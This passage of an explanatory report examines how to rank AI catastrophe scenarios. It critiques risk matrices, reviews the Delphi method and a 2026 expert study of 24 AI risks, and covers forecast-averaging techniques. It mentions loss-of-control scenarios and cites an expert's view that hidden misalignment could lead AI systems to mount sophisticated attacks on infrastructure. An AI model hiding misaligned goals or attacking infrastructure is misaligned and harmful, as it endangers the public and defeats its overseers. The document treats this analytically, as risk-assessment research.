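To see how much this matters in practice, researchers used Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 to put twelve infections that can spread through donated blood on a matrix. The correlation between likelihood and severity was −0.81. Even so, the matrix produced no reversals, in which a smaller risk gets a higher colour than a larger one, and the medium risks were larger than the low ones. The low risks ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference within one colour. To produce a reversal, the researchers had to add four artificial infections based on a curve fitted to the real ones.

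They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. The sample was small, at twelve infections, and the researchers chose the severity numbers themselves, from 10 for the mildest to 100,000 for HIV. Their severity scale rose tenfold with each band and had a separate number for the deadliest infections. The team's matrix puts everything above 1,000 deaths in one top band, so the blood study is little reassurance about that band.

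### What people mean by "unlikely"

Many matrices label their bands with words, so experts who agree on a probability may choose different bands. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to read sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and say what probability each one conveyed. Interpretations of terms such as "unlikely" varied widely and often fell outside the range the panel had defined. Giving the numbers next to the words brought people's answers closer to the definitions.

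Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, asked engineering and safety students in Montana to rate words for likelihood and severity on a scale from 0 to 100. "Almost incredible" had a standard deviation of 31 points, the largest of any likelihood phrase, which makes it a poor label for the rarest events. The students probably agreed with each other more than an international panel would. The researchers discarded 16 of the 100 booklets for having too many unreasonable ratings, and 13 of those came from students whose first language wasn't English.

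If one expert takes "unlikely" to mean 3% and another takes it to mean 15%, they can both put the pathogen in the "unlikely" row and may never notice that they disagree fivefold about its expected deaths. Numerical bands would reveal this disagreement, but people also have trouble with small probabilities. Wall cites research suggesting that people treat probabilities up to about 5% as zero, and the pathogen and loss of control both fall in that range.

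### Experiments on people using matrices

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks, on a matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that compared risks. Each band on the matrix's likelihood axis represented likelihoods about five times as high as the band below it.

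In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix answered 7.6 questions correctly on average and people with only text answered 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75, slightly better than those with only text.

The second experiment changed the labels on the bands. Some people saw 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. People with the larger numbers averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for the rest. The advantage remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the labels.

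The numeric labels seem to have mattered more than the grid. With labels up to 625 and a separate key, people who read plain text averaged 10.9, at least as good as the 10.3 for people with a standard matrix. Even with the better labels, participants got about four in ten questions wrong. The participants were ordinary people looking at one or two risks at a time, and a grid may be more useful for someone who has to compare forty. The experiments tested whether people understood the estimates and did not test whether they could rank real threats correctly.

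Colour can also distort decisions. In studies by the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, people preferred to spend money on reductions that changed a risk's colour, and people who were good with numbers were the most likely to do so. For example, a team could pay to cut a scenario's probability from 5.5% to 4.5% because its cell would turn from red to yellow, when the same money could have cut the probability of an equally harmful scenario from 20% to 10% without changing its colour. The second option would prevent ten times as many expected deaths. The centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

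People who fill in a matrix also tend to avoid its edges. Krisper cites research on this centring bias, and *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* notes that people without a clear opinion may choose the middle band by default. Some designers use an even number of bands to remove the middle, but then an expert who doesn't know the answer has to guess high or low, and the reader can't distinguish this guess from a considered opinion. If the experts avoid bands 1 and 5, a five-by-five grid becomes a three-by-three one, and the rarest and most harmful scenarios get scores closer to those of ordinary ones.

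Experts can also choose a cell because of its colour. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people who know the layout may, consciously or not, pick lower estimates to avoid scrutiny from managers. A team can make this harder by collecting estimates of probability and deaths before it shows anyone the grid.

One alternative lets people show how unsure they are by drawing a rectangle over part of the grid instead of choosing a single cell. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) describe their study, *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, as the first empirical comparison of this kind of format with an ordinary matrix. Healthcare professionals assessed the same scenarios in both formats, and their answers differed systematically between the two, especially for probabilities. The study does not establish which answers were more accurate, but readers can see from a rectangle covering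 half the grid that an expert doesn't know, which they can't see from a single cell.

### The case for matrices, and some repairs

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He argues that they are still very effective for presenting data and getting quick results in a workshop. That is plausible, and a team with forty scenarios to assess in one afternoon may need a quick method. But a plain table of probabilities and death tolls would start much the same discussion without suggesting a ranking.

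Defenders can also argue that a matrix is only for screening out trivial risks. The Ministry of Defence recommends it as a coarse early sift but says it should not be the only technique used for complex or high-consequence issues, and AI catastrophes are both.

Screening by score is dangerous because dropping every scenario that scored below 12 would remove loss of control, the worst of the three. Screening each scenario by the largest risk possible in its cell is safer. A scenario with a probability of at most 1% and at most 40 deaths can't have more than 0.4 expected deaths, so the team can set it aside if its estimates are roughly right. Cells in the open-ended top band have no maximum risk, so the team should never screen out a scenario in one of them.

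Some of the other faults have a remedy. On a logarithmic scale, each band is a fixed multiple of the one before. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × deaths) = log(probability) + log(deaths).

The team should therefore add the ranks on such a scale instead of multiplying them. The International Maritime Organization's guidelines do this, and the Ministry of Defence reproduces their matrix as an example. The team also has to extend the impact axis. If each new band covers death tolls five times as high as the band before it, 2,000 deaths stay in band 5, a million fall in band 9, and 100 million fall in band 12. The next table compares several fixes.

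| Scoring method | Water system | Pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bands, ranks multiplied | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Original bands, ranks added | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Original bands, labels up to 625 multiplied | 78,125 | 15,625 | 3,125 |
| More impact bands, ranks multiplied | 20 | 27 | 24 |
| More impact bands, ranks added | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Expected deaths | 200 | 20,000 | 500,000 |

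Ranks put the three scenarios in the right order only if the team uses more bands and adds the ranks instead of multiplying them. The labels alone, which helped Sutherland's participants, don't correct the order, because they still give 2,000 deaths and 100 million deaths the same number. If the team uses more bands but multiplies the ranks, the water system drops to last place, while the pathogen wrongly stays ahead of loss of control. The team could also extend the labels beyond 625 and multiply them, which would give the same order as adding the ranks.

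### Faults that survive the repairs

A repaired matrix is still coarse. When each band is ten times as high as the one below, as the Ministry of Defence describes, risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100. With the team's fivefold bands, they can differ by a factor of 25. Two scenarios whose ranks add up to the same number may therefore pose different risks, and a scenario that scores one point higher than another may pose the smaller risk.

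Suppose one scenario has a 4.9% chance of killing 3 million people, and another has a 0.21% chance of killing 16 million. Their ranks add up to 12 and 13, so the second scenario ranks higher, even though it has about 34,000 expected deaths and the first has about 147,000. A difference of two points is reliable as long as both scenarios are in bands with upper and lower limits. If harm rises about as fast as likelihood falls, many scenarios will have nearly the same total. The repaired matrix then produces near-ties where the original produced a wrong order, which is an improvement, but the team still needs another way to rank those scenarios.

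A single cell also can't represent a scenario with several possible outcomes. Suppose an AI-aided attack has a 5% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that it kills 500 people and a 10% chance that it starts a pandemic that kills a million. A team that plots only the typical outcome records a 4.5% chance of 500 deaths, or 22.5 expected deaths. The expected toll of the attack is about 5,000 deaths, nearly all from the pandemic. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that choosing which outcome to plot can be difficult. The team could instead plot the two outcomes separately.

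But splitting a scenario into separate entries lowers the score of each part. A 6% chance of a major attack falls in likelihood band 4. If the team divides it evenly among four kinds of attack, each has a 1.5% chance and falls in band 3. With an impact of 5, one red entry that scores 20 on the original matrix becomes four that score 15, though the total danger is the same. Because of the unpacking effect, the sum of the estimated likelihoods may even rise while every part moves down the ranking. A matrix also provides no way to add the parts back together.

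Finally, a matrix cell doesn't include the cost of reducing a risk. Cox objected that this can lead to poor allocation of resources, and better bands don't solve that problem.

A team with numerical estimates can avoid most of these faults by multiplying each scenario's probability by its death toll and ranking the results. Krisper recommends replacing matrices with quantitative methods of this kind, using ranges so that the results reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. Placing a scenario in the 1% to 5% band already requires a numerical estimate, part of which the matrix discards, so the usual objection that nobody has good enough data on rare catastrophes also applies to matrices. Sutherland and colleagues accept that numbers can make a rough assessment look more precise than it is, but think vague words do more harm.

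People might trust risk matrices more if they could check them against events. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to build warnings from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity or impact and to evaluate those warnings consistently. This could work well for storms and floods, which happen often enough to provide a record. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a team ranking them has to look for faults in the matrix itself.

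### Signs that a matrix is misleading

The easiest way to spot a band that is too wide is to look for crowding in the highest impact band. If fifteen of forty scenarios have an impact rating of 5, the matrix ranks those fifteen by likelihood alone. The team should compare the smallest and largest death tolls in the band. If the largest is more than about five times the smallest, the band is wider than the others and needs splitting. The team should check the lowest likelihood band in the same way.

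The team can also move the boundaries between bands, which can change the ranking. Suppose one scenario has a 6% chance of killing 900 people and another has a 4% chance of killing 2,000. On the original matrix they score 4 × 4 and 3 × 5, so the first leads by 16 to 15. If the team moves the boundary between the third and fourth likelihood bands from 5% to 7%, the first scenario drops to 12. If it moves the boundary to 3.5% instead, the second rises to 20. Either change puts the second scenario ahead, so the first led only because the boundary fell between 4% and 6%. The second scenario has more expected deaths, 80 compared with 54.

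A team can run this test in a spreadsheet by shifting each boundary up and down by a third, and then scoring the scenarios once by multiplying the ranks and once by adding them. If the leading scenario changes, the team should compare the probabilities and death tolls directly.

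## Asking experts in rounds: the Delphi method

To rank scenarios by expected deaths, a team needs estimates of each scenario's probability and death toll. For AI catastrophes, it usually has to get these from experts, who often disagree widely. In the Delphi method, a group of experts answers the same questions several times without meeting. Between rounds, each expert sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

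On questions with known answers, the method has usually beaten both ordinary meetings and a plain average of independent answers. It is less clear whether the method helps with AI catastrophes. In a Delphi study published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. The results can separate larger risks from smaller ones but don't support an exact ranking.

### How the rounds work

RAND traces the method to its own research in the late 1940s. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the repeated rounds. A typical panel works like this:

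1. A facilitator sends every expert the same written questions, such as "What is the chance that, by the end of 2035, someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills more than 10,000 people?"
2. The experts answer alone and give their reasons.
3. The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the numbers and arguments.
4. The experts answer again and change their estimates if they wish.
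5. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the median or mean of the final answers as the group's judgement.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains that these features address three problems with meetings. The most talkative person has a large influence on the group, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves the participants' own interests instead of solving the problem. People also give in to pressure to agree, as Solomon Asch's psychology experiments had shown.

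Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous professor or a manager, because nobody knows which answer is theirs. Written summaries leave out most irrelevant talk. A formula produces the group's answer, so nobody has to give in before the panel can finish. Repeated rounds let experts use what others know. An expert who put the pathogen at 8% might lower that estimate after reading that DNA suppliers now screen orders more strictly.

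One drawback of the method is that experts can't question each other directly. Another is that the facilitator decides what to pass on, so a careless one could leave out the panel's best argument. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, a good facilitator can greatly increase the chance of success.

### Does it beat a meeting or an average?

A team can get some of the benefit of a group without rounds by asking several people once and taking the median of their answers. The median is at least as close to the truth as half of those answers. Rounds are therefore worth the trouble only if they improve on a single set of independent answers.

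Dalkey tested this in 1968 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright counted the comparisons published up to 1999. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it did better than other structured procedures.

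The evidence that Delphi beats a plain average is stronger than the evidence that it beats meetings. If Delphi were no better than the alternative, each study without a tie would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 wins in 14 against averages would be under 1%, while the chance of at least five in six against meetings would be 11%. Dalkey's results add some support for Delphi over meetings, since discussion usually made his groups' answers worse than their first ones.

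But a count of wins does not show how large the gains were, and the studies may share the same weaknesses. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, warns that there are few validation studies and that they often omit relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright add that the usual laboratory version differs so much from the original that its results are hard to generalise. Dalkey's students, for instance, were not specialists answering questions about their own field.

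Long-range forecasts are harder than almanac questions. An early RAND panel on future technology correctly foresaw organ transplants and automated translation, but was badly wrong about fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. Researchers could eventually check those forecasts, but they may never be able to check most forecasts about AI catastrophes.

### Agreement without accuracy

Experts' answers usually move closer together from round to round, but this doesn't show that they are becoming more accurate, because the experts may just be adjusting to each other's answers.

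Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI-made pathogen at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%. They see that the median is 4%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their new answers are 2.5%, 3%, 4%, 7% and 17%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, but the median is still 4%, so if the true chance is 1%, the group's answer is as wrong as before.

The mean falls from 9.4% to 6.7%, mostly because the 30% estimate moves the most. A team that uses means would lower its estimate of the scenario's expected loss by more than a quarter, even though no one has learned anything new about pathogens.

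Rounds improve accuracy when the people with the worst answers change them the most, or when a good argument moves everyone. Dalkey found that how much people changed their answers between the first two rounds depended on how far they were from the true answer as well as from the group's median. That is encouraging for almanac questions, since someone who half remembers a fact has a reason to keep their answer. When the question is about an unprecedented AI catastrophe, the people who keep their answers may be more confident without being more accurate.

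In the first round of Dalkey's experiments, the groups' average error rose steadily with the spread of their answers, so a wide spread meant the estimate was probably poor. A narrow spread is weaker evidence of accuracy once people have seen each other's answers, and the spread may also narrow because people who feel outvoted drop out. A team should therefore publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones.

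A Delphi study can also split its experts at random into two panels and give each panel only its own feedback. If one panel's estimates settle between 1% and 3% and the other's between 7% and 12%, each panel has converged on its own starting point. If both settle near 2%, the result doesn't depend on who was in which panel, though both panels could still share the same mistake.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

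For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 826 people they invited from their own database and through colleagues' recommendations, 163 took part. The rest of the panel came through targeted outreach and a public self-nomination form. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

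The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and about 79% were from North America or Europe. Universities employed 102 of them, and leading AI companies employed only nine. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

The risks were the 24 categories of an updated version of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the categories in which they claimed expertise, about eight on average. As a result, 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

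For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
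| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

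Under business as usual, the experts put the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

### One study, several rankings

MIT's public page for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The study's figures for them are below.

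| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

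The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart in severity. False information, the fifth, would have tied for first if every expert on it had moved five of their 100 points from "substantial" to "severe".

Ranking the threats by their chance of catastrophe gives a different order. Weapons and cyberattacks come second. Competitive dynamics (a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems) drop to fourth among these five. AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, isn't among the five, but its chance of catastrophe was about 17%, well above the figure for false information.

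The intervals for all five risks overlap, but that doesn't prove that any two risks are equal. The difference between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15 if the groups of raters were independent, so that difference is probably real. The difference between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is 4.9 points, with an interval from about −2 to 12, so it's unclear which of the two ranks higher. The intervals measure only how the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If AI experts as a group are too worried or too relaxed, the true values could lie far outside the intervals.

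Accounting for mitigations gives a third ranking. Environmental harm, at 12%, ties with dangerous capabilities and weapons, while competitive dynamics fall to 7%. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether a large fall means that a risk is easier to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or that it had further to fall. They also didn't ask which measures would work, so a team can't use these figures to decide where its money would do the most good.

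Finally, all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth but ranked 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that some risks may be more noticeable to people outside the field, or that experts care about things the severity scale misses.

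### What an average severity leaves out

Mean severity, like the ranks on a risk matrix, treats the five levels as equally far apart. Suppose risk A has a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, 30% of severe, 20% of substantial and 30% of minor, while risk B has 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Their mean severities are 3.4 and 3.5, so B ranks higher. But if a catastrophe kills 10 million people and a severe event kills 10,000, A has about four times as many expected deaths.

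The top level also has no upper limit, so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe could be mostly a chance of $100 billion losses or mostly a chance of human extinction.

MIT's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, plots each risk's expected severity against its likelihood of significant harm. Both measures come from the same 100 points, which each expert distributes across severity levels. When an expert moves points to higher levels, expected severity rises, and the likelihood of significant harm often does too. The two measures are therefore not independent evidence that a risk in the top right corner is serious.

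### A million deaths or $100 billion

The scale treats a million deaths as equal to $100 billion in damage, or $100,000 a death. US agencies assessing regulations often value preventing a death at $10 million or more. At that value, a million deaths would equal at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

Several experts complained about the low financial threshold. One pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, the loss would count as a catastrophe even if society was flourishing. Others believed that scams or cyberattacks were already costing more than $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion within five years, so a "catastrophe" would be almost certain even if nobody died.

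A few answers like that can have a large effect, because the study reports means. Suppose nine experts give a 5% chance of catastrophe and a tenth, who is counting the cost of scams, gives 100%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 14.5%, which puts the risk over the 10% line.

It was also unclear how much harm to attribute to AI. One expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them from getting transplants. The survey could count all the resulting deaths, or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI might only have become associated with the risks without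 increasing them.

The researchers concede much of this. Six people who tested the scale found an earlier threshold of $10 billion too low, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion, which left no level for a loss of $50 billion. They argue that any single scale covering 24 risks will be imprecise, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one. That is a fair defence of the scale as a research tool, but the probabilities are still unsuitable for comparison with deaths from other causes.

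It also weakens the headline about 18 risks. According to a footnote in the paper, 10% is a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold, and small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The same footnote describes the probabilities as summaries of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. But the main text argues that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The comparison would be more convincing if the experts had given separate probabilities for deaths and for financial losses.

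### Overlapping risks, separate panels

An AI-aided pathogen attack could count as both a use of weapons and a result of dangerous capabilities. Some experts would also blame competitive dynamics, because a company rushed out an unsafe model, or governance failure, because no regulator stopped the release. According to the supplement, the researchers chose these categories partly because their designers meant them to be mutually exclusive. In the paper, the researchers acknowledge that weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap in practice.

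The probabilities therefore can't be added or combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event. MIT Sloan warns readers not to turn the results into a single figure, and the paper says the experts never judged the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. A government that divided its budget in proportion to the 24 probabilities would pay for some scenarios several times over.

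Most categories are also too broad to be threat scenarios, so a team can't use the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks as the probability of a pathogen attack. The researchers reply that finer categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

Because different people rated each risk, part of the ranking may reflect differences between the panels. Specialists in AI weapons may know more about them than others do, but may also have chosen the subject because it worried them. If they are more easily alarmed than the specialists in false information, weapons will rank higher even if both dangers are the same size. A team could check for this by having all its experts rate a few of the same risks. If the weapons specialists also give higher figures than everyone else for risks outside their field, they are probably more pessimistic in general.

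Self-selection may have raised the probabilities overall, since the researchers accept that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The answer form may also have raised them, because people tend to spread probability evenly across the options, and an even split across five levels gives each one 20%. The researchers also recruited people for their knowledge of AI, without requiring a scored forecasting record. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, though for much larger catastrophes. The researchers defend recruiting AI experts by arguing that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a reasonable argument about the order of the risks, but a weaker one about the size of the probabilities.

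### Did the rounds change anything?

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives figures for how much the answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the second and third rounds changed the ranking. The researchers have made their data public, so others could work this out.

The experts saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments, and summaries that the researchers produced with the help of AI. The supplement quotes some people who changed their minds. One raised their estimates for competitive dynamics after reading the comments and deciding that a race could lead companies to cut corners on safety. Another changed their rating of schools' vulnerability to failures among interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. Others read the comments and kept their answers. The researchers selected these quotations to illustrate the reasoning, so the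 quotations don't show how common changes were.

The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving them unchanged the easiest choice. An unchanged estimate might mean that the expert had considered the objections and rejected them, or that they were in a hurry. A team running its own panel could leave the boxes blank and ask for a sentence explaining each answer, at least for scenarios near the top of the ranking.

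The panel did not agree on severity. The researchers tested for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but for severity they reported averages instead. Experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement was greater for risks without historical precedents, including misalignment, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average probability of catastrophe.

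### What a team can use

The study's results are good enough for sorting risks into broad tiers. A team ranking risks by chance of catastrophe could put dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, misalignment and competitive dynamics in a first tier without ordering them. It should mark misalignment and competitive dynamics as doubtful, because their chances of catastrophe fall below 10% with mitigations. Environmental harm also deserves a closer look because its chance stays above 10% with mitigations, though only 34 people rated it. Risks such as overreliance could go in a lower tier, unless the team is more concerned about gradual harm than about catastrophes.

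The written reasons may be more useful than the averages, because they show what the experts disagree about. On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought hidden misalignment could then lead to long, sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each causing smaller economic and social damage. A team can turn this disagreement into questions it can answer with evidence, such as how long AI systems can work unaided and how often tests miss bad behaviour.

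Other disagreements were about what the question meant. One expert thought lack of transparency did no significant harm in itself and only contributed to other risks, while another blamed it for deaths that had already happened. Averaging their probabilities mixes answers to two different questions. In early Delphi studies, too, opinions sometimes clustered around two values, which an average would have hidden.

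Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their method could not. There is little reason to expect that, since eight weeks of argument in the 2023 project on AI risk barely reduced disagreement. A more modest follow-up would be to give the whole panel a few specific scenarios, ask for separate estimates of deaths and financial losses, and publish the answers from every round.

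## Forecasting, correcting and averaging probabilities

A Delphi panel gives the team each expert's probability for each scenario. Forecasting researchers have found that they can make such estimates more accurate by briefly training people in probability, scoring forecasts against what happened, correcting answers that break the rules of probability, and averaging several people's answers. These methods have better evidence than most structured analytic techniques, but most of that evidence comes from questions that resolve fairly soon, and very little of it concerns catastrophes.

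### Training, teams and selection

Much of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and teamwork.

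Brief training improved forecasts modestly. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, describes a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, compared with 41% for forecasters with an hour of training. The most useful lesson was to start from the base rate of similar events and then adjust for the details of the case.

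A base rate for an AI catastrophe is much harder to find. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event next year as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of times it has happened in *n* years. In the past 50 years, no group has carried out a biological attack that killed 10,000 people, so the rule gives 1/52, or about 2%. If the team counts only the four years in which capable chatbots have existed, the rule gives 1/6, or 17%. Training teaches people to look for a base rate, but it can't show them which of these periods to use.

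In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. According to fp21, this advantage disappears when someone at the top makes the decisions or when the group starts from an overly optimistic estimate.

Each year the project grouped its most accurate 2% or so of forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. Credentials were a poor predictor of accuracy. fp21 reports that regional specialists were no better at forecasting events in their own region, and people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders. People also forecast better when they expected to be judged on their accuracy instead of their process. A manager who checks only whether analysts filled in their matrices correctly may therefore be encouraging them to focus on process over accuracy.

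To produce its final forecasts, the project averaged people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with good records, and moved the average away from 50%. Tetlock and Gardner report that these final forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

### Correcting answers that don't add up

Suppose an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. These probabilities add up to 120%. One way to correct them is to find the closest set that adds up to 100%, meaning the set with the smallest sum of squared changes. This spreads the excess equally, lowering each probability by five points to give 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

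Researchers applied this correction to the answers of 50 UK analysts who had judged which tribe a captured man belonged to, half of them using ACH. It cut the mean absolute error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, without any more work from the analysts. Dividing each answer by the analyst's total would have reduced the error slightly further, to 0.13.

For rare threats, dividing is much safer than subtracting. Suppose the four answers are 1%, 39%, 50% and 30%, which total 120%. Subtracting to reach the closest coherent set reduces the 1% to zero, which would remove that scenario from the ranking. Dividing by 1.2 leaves it at 0.8%.

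Neither method can correct a wrong ranking of the four hypotheses, because both lower every estimate without changing the order. They also apply only when exactly one of the possibilities will happen. The probabilities of forty separate threat scenarios can correctly add up to more than 100%.

### Averaging fifty analysts

The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the improvement came from the first few analysts. Adding a second and then a third each made a significant difference, but no later addition did.

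But averaging shrank the error of random answers by a similar amount. Random answers average out at about 25% for each tribe. The correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so answering 25% for every tribe gives an error of only 0.135. That is lower than the analysts' individual error of 0.15 after the correction, even though the 25% answer uses no information about the captured man. Much of the 61% reduction therefore came from cancelling out extreme answers, so it isn't a good measure of pooled knowledge.

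The results for ranking are more encouraging. As the groups grew, the order of the analysts' averaged estimates moved steadily closer to the correct order, while that of the averaged random estimates did not improve. The test used a single problem with four possible answers, but the result suggests that a team that cares mainly about the order should average several people's estimates.

### Which average to use

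When experts disagree widely, the choice of average can determine the ranking. Suppose five experts put the chance of losing control of an AI system at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and all five put the chance of an equally harmful attack on a power grid at 2%. Loss of control ranks first under the arithmetic mean (5.2%), but second under the median (1%) or the geometric mean (about 0.6%).

| Type of average | Loss of control | Power grid |
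|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.7% | 2% |

The method in the last row converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives low estimates much more influence than the mean does.

The mean is correct if the team thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20% adds four percentage points to the combined estimate. The median is safer if the team suspects that the 20% estimate came from a misunderstanding. The team should report the rankings produced by both the mean and the median.

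Medians can also fail to add up to 100% when experts divide probability among several outcomes. If three experts answer 80/10/10, 10/80/10 and 10/10/80, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%. Means always add up to 100% if each expert's answers do. For this reason, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) uses means to show how experts divided their probability among several outcomes. For yes-or-no questions it uses medians, alongside a version that corrects for the experts' pessimism.

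Pushing an average away from 50%, as the Good Judgment Project did, is called extremising. It can help because each person knows only part of the evidence and so tends to be too cautious. The same kind of correction also removed much of the underconfidence in the Canadian intelligence forecasts. A common formula is *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), with *a* greater than 1. If *a* is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, but a forecast of 1% becomes 0.01%, which cuts the scenario's expected loss by a factor of about a hundred, so a team should not apply a correction tuned on elections and ceasefires to its estimates of catastrophes.

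### Giving some experts more weight

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions. Each expert estimates ten or more quantities whose true values the facilitator knows or will soon learn, giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The model gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and give narrow ranges, and it can give poorly calibrated experts no weight.

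Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI-made pathogen at 1%, 6% and 30%, and their answers to test questions earn them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and zero. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6%, or 2.5%, while the plain mean is 12.3%. Weighting cuts the estimate by a factor of about five, so it matters a great deal whether the test questions measure the right skill.

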